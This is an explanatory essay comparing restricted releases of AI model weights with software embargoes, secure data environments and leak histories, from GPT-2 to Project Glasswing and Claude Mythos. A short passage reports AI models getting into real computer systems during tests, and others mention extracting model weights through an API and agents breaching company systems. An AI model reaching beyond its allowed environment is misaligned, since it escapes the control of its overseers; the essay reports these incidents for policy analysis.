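OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, according to its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise the model's text. OpenAI gave its partners a copy under a noncommercial agreement, a secure interface for querying the model, or both. No leak from any of them is publicly known, as one would expect of four carefully chosen partners over less than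 nine months.

Outsiders built their own version instead. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published one, partly to show that it was possible. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The public therefore had a similar model about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before OpenAI released its own full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, the group that published GPT-J, had decided not to publish his own version after talking to other researchers.

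OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. By November, a Cornell survey had found that readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's articles at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Middlebury's researchers had also got GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies by training it further on extremist writing.

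The work on detection was less encouraging. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that judged 95% of each kind correctly would flag 9,500 posts by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be by people. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and nobody achieved that before the release.

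The feared misuse barely appeared. OpenAI monitored forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign that they were writing the software to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. The company acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. In late October a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to write about 1,000 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of all the comments. He was testing the website's defences and told the agency afterwards. OpenAI had not yet published the largest version of GPT-2, so he apparently didn't need it.

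Propagandists did use language models later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its services, but those campaigns had much better models than GPT-2. Since little harm followed the release of the full GPT-2, the delay can't have prevented much. OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019, and it could always reverse a decision to wait.

Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and the accusation has lasted. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both the GPT-2 release and Anthropic's 2026 launch. Other researchers objected that secrecy would slow work on defences. The developers of GROVER, a similar model for writing fake news, argued that the best detector of a model's text was the model itself, so developers should publish their models. OpenAI's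 tests partly contradicted this, since a different kind of model detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

Critics also object that the developer chooses who examines its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board pick the early recipients, so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. OpenAI had negotiated with each partner separately, which took a lot of work even with only four partners.

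### Embargoes on software flaws

Security researchers have much more experience with temporary secrets. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms the flaw and sends users a patch, and the finder publishes the details later. By convention, the details come out 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report.

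The details of a software vulnerability lose their value to attackers as users install the patch. This can take a long time, and WannaCry spread through computers that still lacked a patch released two months earlier. But the finder doesn't need to trust anyone to keep the details secret forever.

Embargoes are harder to manage when many organisations have to act together. Several companies and volunteer groups distribute their own versions of the Linux operating system, built largely from the same code. If one distributor publishes a patch before the others, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack users of the other versions. The distributors therefore warn one another about flaws on a private mailing list run by the security project Openwall. The list's rules limit every embargo to 14 days and encourage shorter ones. Anyone who wants a longer embargo has to keep the flaw off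 the list.

The distributors had reason to be strict. Their previous list, vendor-sec, closed in March 2011 after its administrator found that an intruder had broken into the server and could have been reading reports of unpatched flaws. When he announced this, the intruder came back and wrecked the machine.

A short limit helps because the risk of a leak grows with time as well as with the number of people who know. Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of letting a secret out, independently of the others. If 200 people know about a flaw, the chance that it stays secret is

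0.999^(200 × 0.5) ≈ 90% for half a month

0.999^(200 × 7) ≈ 25% for seven months

Companies tried to keep Meltdown and Spectre secret for seven months. These weaknesses in the design of processors let one program read another's data. Jann Horn, a Google researcher, reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Patching them required changes to all the major operating systems, and some of the changes slowed computers down. The companies agreed to publish everything on 9 January 2018.

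The embargo lasted 216 days and ended six days early because preparations for the fix gave the flaw away. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change whose stated purpose didn't seem to justify the hurry. On 26 December an AMD engineer posted a message describing the kind of attack the change would stop. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

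The embargo gave the largest companies most of what they wanted. Google and other big cloud providers had protected many of their machines before the news came out, and no attack before then is publicly known. Smaller cloud companies and some operating system projects heard about the flaws from the press. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that Intel had for months prevented the Linux companies it had told from working together. Even with seven months to prepare, Intel released a faulty update, and on 22 January it advised customers to stop installing it because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

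### Microsoft's early warnings

In 2008, Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program, through which it tells member security companies about flaws shortly before it publishes the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. To write those protections, the companies need to know how an attack would work, which is the same information an attacker needs.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code for triggering the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own data in it. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The public leak came after the patch, so users who had updated promptly were safe from it.

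The timing was worse in 2025, when attackers began to exploit flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, the day before Microsoft issued a patch on 8 July. Members of the programme had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and Microsoft investigated whether one of them had passed the information on. It blamed the attacks on three groups based in China. The first patch was incomplete, and the attackers broke into hundreds of organisations.

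No one has proved that the programme leaked in this case. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so others knew to look for a flaw and could have found it themselves. Microsoft still changed its rules. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

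Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within 48 hours. An honest Chinese member might have had to choose between breaking Microsoft's contract and breaking the law. Vetting the member's staff would not have removed this conflict. An AI developer that sends weights abroad could face the same problem if a government demands a copy.

### What Glasswing's partners did with their head start

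Anthropic began the largest recent experiment of this kind on 7 April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and patch flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Some people gained access without permission, but most attackers had to wait for this model or a comparable one.

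The partners found far more flaws than anyone was used to handling. By 22 May they had counted over 10,000 that they considered serious. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that a later survey of some of the partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found from April to July, whether or not they were patched. Anthropic believes the true impact was at least five times higher.

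Outsiders can check the progress of repairs only for open-source software, which Anthropic has scanned itself with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
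| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share of flaws with a patch doubled. Between the two dates, projects received six or seven new reports for every patch they produced. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

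The backlog may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and some of those may be mistaken. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,862 reports that security firms had confirmed, two thirds of those would still lack a patch. Projects may also have fixed some flaws without announcing it. On the other hand, the count includes published patches that users may not have installed.

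In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's count is much higher, at 629, probably because the ledger hides most details of a flaw until its embargo ends. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, judged part of VulnCheck's criticism sound but said part relied on a reading that Anthropic's numbers don't support. It also pointed out that the public count omits patches that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products.

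VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. It took this as a sign that the flaws weren't very dangerous. But a successful head start for defenders would produce the same result, because software makers usually patch flaws before they become public.

The shortage of people to fix flaws explains much of the difference between Mozilla and the open-source projects. Mozilla controls Firefox and pays engineers to maintain it, while many open-source programs are maintained by volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. They also had to deal with false alarms. The project behind curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports it received from a newer Anthropic scanning service as not being security flaws, rated six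 as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by September, five months after Glasswing began. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The delay was worth having, since defenders patched hundreds of flaws in open-source programs and many more in their own products, but it was too short for them to finish the work.

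### When a delay is enough

The successful embargoes had an end date that the participants knew, which limited how long anyone had to keep quiet. They involved few people, at least for most of their duration. The recipients could do useful work before the embargo ended, and that work made the secret less dangerous.

| | Known end date | Few recipients | Recipients could use the time | Preparation reduced the harm |
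|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No, OpenAI decided at each stage | Yes, four | Yes, for research | Little, as detectors stayed unreliable |
| Linux distributors' list | Yes, within 14 days | Fairly few | Yes | Yes |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, if told early | Yes |
| Microsoft's programme | Yes, the day of the patch | No, dozens of companies | Yes | Yes, unless a member leaked |
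| Project Glasswing | No | About 50, later 200 | Yes, if they had enough engineers | Yes, where users installed patches |

A release of weights to approved researchers can easily meet one of these conditions, because the developer decides how many recipients to approve. OpenAI chose four partners for GPT-2, while Meta approved 668 organisations for OPT-175B.

A temporary restriction has an end date only if the developer intends to publish. Stability AI intended to publish Stable Diffusion, so the leak ended the restriction less than two weeks early. If a developer gives out weights and later decides that the model is too dangerous to publish, the restriction becomes permanent, but the recipients still have their copies.

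A restriction on one model may lose its effect when other developers release comparable open models. If open models trail by four to seven months, a developer could treat a gated release as an embargo of about that length and plan to finish the defensive work in that time. That leaves little time to study a model's effects on society. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on these effects takes several weeks at best and sometimes years.

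Researchers can measure what a model is capable of, as Middlebury did with GPT-2, and invent better safeguards, but they usually can't do the most urgent work. A university laboratory that discovers a flaw in a hospital's software, for example, still has to wait for the manufacturer to patch it and the hospital to install the patch. A few months of warning would probably do little against other harms, such as fake sexual images of real people or engineered viruses.

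The people who can make repairs mostly don't need the weights. Glasswing's partners found flaws through hosted access, and Microsoft's members get descriptions of flaws rather than the tools used to find them. The case for a delay therefore supports early hosted access more than it supports sending out copies of the weights. A laboratory that studies the model's internals may still need more than ordinary hosted access, but its work rarely has a deadline.

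## Hosted models and secure data environments

Hosted access can fail in two ways. Someone may use a model or dataset without permission, which the owner can stop after discovering it, or someone may take a copy, which the owner can't undo. News reports tend to call both of these leaks.

Statistical offices let outsiders work on files without taking copies away long before AI companies offered hosted models. Their experience is the best available guide to how well hosting works over decades.

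### Records that stay on the owner's computers

The US Census Bureau holds the individual answers that people and companies give in its surveys, along with some of their tax records. Since 1994 it has let outside researchers analyse such records at what are now called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. A history by the Census Bureau describes seven centres in the early 2000s, and the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* gives the number as 37 in September 2025. The procedure, as the Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) explains it, has four main steps:

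1. The researcher proposes a project, which usually has to benefit the bureau's own statistical programmes. Approval takes 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), and longer if a state government also has to agree.

2. The bureau investigates the researcher's background, takes fingerprints and requires an oath of secrecy that lasts for life. Breaking it can mean a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison.

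3. The researcher works in a locked room, at a terminal with no hard drive and no internet connection. The records stay on the bureau's servers elsewhere. The bureau forbids laptops and memory sticks, and it lets only some researchers connect from outside the centres.

4. To take out results, the researcher submits them for an output check. Bureau staff examine them and email back whatever they approve.

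Researchers may keep their phones in the room, though they can't make calls or go online there. So the main deterrent to photographing the screen is the threat of prison.

The output check is harder than it sounds, because two harmless tables can give away a secret together. Suppose that one table puts the average income of a town's 12 dentists at $150,000, and another puts the average of the 11 who have lived there for more than a year at $145,000. Anyone can then work out what the newcomer earns:

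12 × $150,000 − 11 × $145,000 = $205,000

The bureau therefore makes researchers report the size of every group their results define, even indirectly, and tracks everything a project has already taken out. It prefers the results of statistical models to large tables, and discourages researchers from taking out preliminary results they don't mean to publish.

OpenSAFELY, which the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built with England's health service in 2020, is stricter because researchers never see the patient records. It covers 58 million patients, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), and their records stay in the data centres of the two companies that supply most family doctors' software. A researcher writes a program using randomly generated dummy records, then submits it for the system to run on the real ones (OpenSAFELY, 2026). Every program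 is public, so anyone who tried to use one to extract records would leave public evidence of the attempt.

The results first appear inside the secure environment, where a filter blocks very large files and certain file types. The researcher checks the results for anything that could identify a patient, then requests permission to take some of them out. Two trained checkers then mark each file as approved, approved subject to changes, or rejected, as the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes. Half of the 84 projects covered by the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) had made no more than two requests, which helps explain how a small team can handle the checking.

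| | Research data centres | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|
| In use since | 1994 | 2020 |
| Projects | More than 600 when the bureau first published a list | More than 200, from about 30 organisations, by spring 2026 |
| Can researchers see individual records? | Yes, on the terminal | No |
| Time for an output check | At least six weeks | A reply within seven days is the target |
| Who or what is left out | Anyone who has not lived in the US for three of the last five years | Doctors' notes, letters and images |
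| Copies publicly known to have escaped | None | None |

This is a much better record than that of UK Biobank's platform, which had no output check. Hosting seems to need an output check to work well.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Biobank had far more users. It has approved more than 20,000 scientists, whereas people made only 317 applications for confidential data from all US federal statistical agencies in 2025, according to the SAP Governance Board's *2025 SAP Annual Report*. Neither service publishes a full history of attempted breaches. Attackers can also target the host instead of the researchers. In January 2020 they got into servers that the Census Bureau's own staff used for remote access. The bureau said those servers did not give access to the 2020 census networks, but a government inspector criticised it for discovering and reporting the attack late.

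The main drawback for researchers is delay. Someone who needs three rounds of results from a research data centre waits months for approval, then at least 18 weeks for the results. The bureau won't release results that fall outside the approved project, so a researcher who notices something unexpected may have to apply again. Bondurant (2022) notes that local groups of universities usually pay to maintain the centres. This favours scientists who work near a centre at an institution that contributes. OpenSAFELY was limited to research on COVID-19 for its first five years. NHS England opened it to other subjects in July 2025, in a pilot that runs until March 2027, according to the Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*.

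Governments are nevertheless moving towards this model for health data. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* points out that the European Health Data Space, a recent EU law, calls for routine use of secure environments. On 2 July 2026 Britain's Department of Health and Social Care issued *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance for government-funded organisations that hold people's genetic data. It covers how to decide who gets access, which security rules apply to the organisations' staff and computers, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. Strict rules make sense for genetic data because a person can't replace a genome after a leak, and it also reveals a good deal about their relatives.

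### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, giving access to 12 named partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations. Members of a private Discord group that collects information about unreleased models began using it without authorisation the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models.

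Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, after members of the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration. By then they had been using the model regularly for two weeks. They said they were only curious, and they had apparently not used it to attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and had no evidence that the group had gone beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's core systems.

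*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls the incident a leak, but nobody is known to have obtained the weights. The group could use the model only while Anthropic's servers kept responding to its requests.

Still, an owner has to notice unauthorised use before ending it. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, and people with worse intentions would not have told a journalist. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so something like this "was bound to happen". He also thought China must already have got in, which was a guess, but a reasonable one for a defender to plan around.

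Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under the US order of 12 June. Some organisations with the older preview kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and gave the authorities the partners' details.

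People who favour open weights can also fairly cite these events. ENISA had done nothing wrong, but it lost a tool for defending European networks because of a decision in Washington. An agency with its own copy could have carried on working. An owner can usefully revoke criminals' access, but users also have to worry that someone else could make the owner revoke theirs.

By November 2026 Anthropic was selling one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model without some of those safeguards. Approved organisations get fewer refusals, but they don't receive the model's weights. If an employee lends a login to a friend, as happened at UK Biobank, the friend can use the more permissive version until Anthropic notices.

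Banning accounts can't undo distillation that has already happened. In September, American intelligence and security agencies warned about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" efforts from China (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

### Could someone steal the weights from the owner?

Withholding a model's weights achieves little if a thief can steal them from the developer. No leading AI company is publicly known to have had the weights of a model that it only hosted stolen. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a company might never detect one or might not disclose it.

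In a smaller theft in early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of it in July 2024 from *The New York Times* and might still not know if the newspaper's sources had said nothing. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the theft because the hacker had taken no customer information and had not reached the systems where it built its models.

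Detection can be slow as well. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computers to a personal account. He had started in May 2022 and continued for about a year, and Google discovered the copying months after he stopped. The files described chips and software and did not include model weights.

More recent break-ins have come from people testing the companies' defences. In September 2026, members of a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). In October, the start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

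Cathedral's testers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then got in through another company's business program, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* story. They saw salary information and staff conversations about advanced models. Anthropic said they had not touched any weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed the route the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of the test. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who read the report for the newspaper, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

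Several of Anthropic's security failures involved outside suppliers. The Mythos group came in through a contractor and Cathedral through purchased software. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases of a different kind, in which the company's models got into real computer systems during tests. The models should have had no internet connection, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. None of these cases involved stolen weights, but they suggest that the number of companies with some kind of access matters even when only one of them holds the weights.

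The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research institute RAND published in 2024. Its authors listed 38 ways of stealing a model, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. They also defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
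| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who spend moderate effort on the target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading states' hackers |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND urged developers to keep fewer copies of the weights on fewer systems and to give fewer employees access to them. It expected some of the measures required for level 5 to take years to develop.

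More than two years later, the leading companies had apparently not got past the middle of the scale. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, as saying they were "not even fully" there. She wanted them to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can reach, which would also slow their research.

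Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said RAND had conducted them without seeing the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not confirm the newspaper's report. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of software flaws. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either.

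A hosted model sends out only its answers, which are much smaller than its weights, so the host can limit outgoing data enough to slow a theft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If a server can send out one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than nine days to extract an 810-gigabyte model such as Llama 3.1 405B, and someone may notice in that time. The limit has to apply to each server separately, because a busy service as a whole sends out far more data. A billion answers a day at two kilobytes each come to two terabytes, more than twice the size of that model. A developer that offers gated downloads can't protect its weights this way, because it has to send the whole file with every download.

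How much a developer gains by refusing to give out copies depends on how well it guards its own. Suppose that the developer has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year and that each of 50 recipients would have a 1% chance, all independently. With hosted access, the total risk is 2%. With gated downloads, it is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 41%

If the developer's own risk is 30%, sharing copies raises the total from 30% to 58%. Refusing copies still helps, but it no longer makes the weights safe. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies can say which case is more realistic. But if well-funded companies struggle to reach level 3, few university laboratories are likely to do better.

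### Research on a model that stays where it is

Shevlane suggests that outside scientists send in programs for the developer to run on a model's internals, which is similar to how OpenSAFELY works. Scientists could test their programs on a small open model first, much as OpenSAFELY's users test theirs on dummy records.

The method already works for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University, hosts models that are too big for most laboratories to run, including Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher writes a program that specifies which of the model's internal numbers to read or change during a calculation, and the service runs it and returns the results. The project exists to save scientists the cost of hardware, and the weights are already public, so its staff have had no reason to test whether a determined user could steal them.

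An output check should be easier for weights than for patients' records, because a few weights are useless on their own, while a single line about one patient can do harm. If each researcher can take out 100 megabytes a week, one person would need about 156 years to remove all 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, and 50 people would need about three. A size limit would therefore replace most of the checking by staff, who could concentrate on unusual requests.

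A limit on file size would not protect everything a developer wants to keep secret. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. The API returned numerical scores for possible next words as well as text, and with enough scores the researchers could solve for the weights that had produced them. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. The final layer is a small part of a model, and researchers with access to every layer would see much more. They could also find a way round the model's safeguards, or learn how the developer had built it, which would help a competitor re-create it. Either discovery might fit on one page, so the limit would not stop it.

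Deeper access would still supply much of what researchers now need the weights for:

| Kind of research | With ordinary hosted access | With deeper remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Training the model further | Sometimes, within the developer's limits | Yes, on the developer's computers |
| Reading or changing its internal calculations | No | Yes |
| Making the model smaller or combining it with another | No | Yes, but the new model has to stay there too |
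| Testing it on different hardware | No | Only on hardware the developer has |
| Repeating an experiment years later | Only if the developer keeps the model running | The same |

The technical obstacles look smaller than the problem of who decides which projects to approve. The Census Bureau and NHS England also make that choice, but neither sells a product that an unwelcome finding could discredit. An AI developer would be choosing its own critics, and because their programs would run on its computers, it would also learn what they were working on before they published.

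Anthropic's experience with its test incidents suggests that preparing for outside review can itself expose mistakes. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases in which a model had got into a real system. Its staff then found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They came across the set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

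Transcripts don't show what happens inside a model, however, and no leading developer is publicly known to give outside scientists in general the remote access they would need to study it. Providing that access would cost money, because the developer would have to write the software, check the outputs and set aside processors that it could otherwise use for paying customers. A public body could pay part of that cost, as governments do for confidential statistics, and could insist on choosing the projects in return. It could also pay to keep retired models available. Storing old weights is cheap, but researchers can't repeat an experiment on a retired model unless someone also keeps expensive processors available to run it.

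## How long restrictions lasted

Some restrictions on software, keys and data lasted a week and others have lasted for decades. The table below compares the main cases. "None known" means no unauthorised copy is publicly known, and "unknown" means no public evidence settles the matter.

It also includes dbGaP, the American genetic archive that Özcan and colleagues want AI developers to imitate. The National Institutes of Health, which owns it, is one of the few owners that publish the number of approvals as well as failures. By July 2018 it had approved 42,292 requests for data and found 38 violations of its rules, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*.

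| Item | Kind of access | Approximate holders | Time to first leak | Time to general availability | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Gated download | Unknown | 6 or 7 days | 6 or 7 days | Leak |
| Stable Diffusion | Gated download | 1,000 | 7 days | 7 days | Leak, then planned publication |
| Mistral's model | Gated download | A few customers | 4 months at most | 4 months at most | Leak |
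| OPT-175B | Gated download | 668 organisations | Unknown, perhaps 17 months | 2 months | Re-creation |
| GPT-2, full size | Gated download or hosted access | 4 institutions at most | None known | 6 months | Re-creation, then publication |
| AlphaFold 3 | Hosted access, later gated download | Unknown | None known | 4 to 6 months | Re-creation |
| GPT-3 | Hosted access | The owner | None known | 25 to 33 months | Re-creation |
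| Claude Mythos Preview | Hosted access | The owner | None known | 5 months, for hacking | Re-creation |
| UK Biobank downloads | Gated download | 4,000 projects | 10 years | Parts only, after 10 years | Owner moved to hosted access |
| UK Biobank platform | Hosted access without an output check | 5,000 users a month | 5 years | Not reached | Owner closed it for repairs |
| dbGaP | Gated download | 42,292 approved requests | Unknown | Not reached | Continues |
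| Census research data centres | Secure data environment | The owner | None known since 1994 | Not reached | Continues |
| OpenSAFELY | Secure data environment | 2 software companies | None known since 2020 | Not reached | Continues |
| US diplomatic cables | Copies for newspapers | A few newspapers at first | Unknown | 1 year | Carelessness, then publication |
| Snowden's archive | Copies for journalists | Very few for the full set | None known since 2013 | Not reached | Continues |
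| Unix source code | Gated download | Unknown | Probably a few years | 20 years | Leak |
| Windows 2000 source code | Gated download | 2 partners | About 3½ years | About 3½ years, for parts | Leak |
| MCNP | Gated download | 23,000 copies | Unknown | Not reached | Continues |
| Cobalt Strike | Licensed copy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cracked copies, partly suppressed |
| EternalBlue | Nobody outside | Unknown | Unknown | 5 years or more | Theft |
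| DVD keys | Locked copy | Every buyer | 3 years | 3 years | Extraction |
| HDCP master key | Locked copy | Every licensee, in part | Unknown | 9 years or more | Probably extraction |
| RC4 | Locked copy | Unknown | 7 years | 7 years | Leak or extraction |
| TETRA ciphers | Locked copy | Every radio owner | 26 years | 28 years | Extraction |
| Xbox One start-up program | Locked copy | Every buyer | 12 years | 12 years | Extraction |
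| Meltdown and Spectre | Embargo | Unknown, and growing | Unknown | 7 months | Outsiders worked it out |

Restrictions tend to last longer on things outsiders can't rebuild, which is the clearest pattern in these cases. The public got all eight AI models, or rough equivalents, within three years, and seven of them within about six months. Some of the equivalents were only loosely comparable to the originals, and rivals took about 20 months to match AlphaFold 3 overall. Nobody can re-create half a million people's medical histories or a spy agency's memos, so the owners of those files only have to prevent copying. They gain much more from guarding copies well than an AI developer does, because others can build an equivalent model without a copy.

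Where the file is kept also matters. The hosted models and the two secure data environments with an output check have no known leaks. The evidence is stronger for the data environments because one has run for more than 30 years.

The number of holders alone is a poor guide to whether a restricted release will leak. The Windows code leaked from one of two partners and Mistral's model from one of a few customers, while no public leak of MCNP is documented even though 23,000 copies were distributed. Demand seems to matter at least as much, since many outsiders wanted LLaMA and few people have a reason to want an illicit copy of MCNP.

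Leaks also spread faster than they used to. Students were photocopying the Unix code many years before anyone posted it online, whereas LLaMA was available to everyone on the day it leaked.

### A model of the wait

A little arithmetic shows how the number of holders and the speed of re-creation work together. Suppose that *N* holders each leak at a constant rate of *h* a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has leaked after *t* years is

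1 − e^(−Nht)

where e is about 2.718, and the average wait for the first leak is 1/(Nh) years. Take *h* = 1%. With 5,000 holders, *Nh* is 50 leaks a year, so the average wait is a fiftieth of a year, or about 7 days. With 40 holders it is 2.5 years.

Outsiders may also build and publish an equivalent. If they do this at a rate of *r* a year, the average time until the public has the model or an equivalent falls to

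1/(Nh + r)

A rate of *r* = 2 means that re-creation takes six months on average. The table gives average waits for several values, all with *h* = 1% except in the last row:

| Holders | No re-creation | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| 500 | 2.4 months | 2 months | 1.7 months | 1.5 months |
| 40 | 30 months | 8.6 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
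| 40 who never leak | Forever | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |

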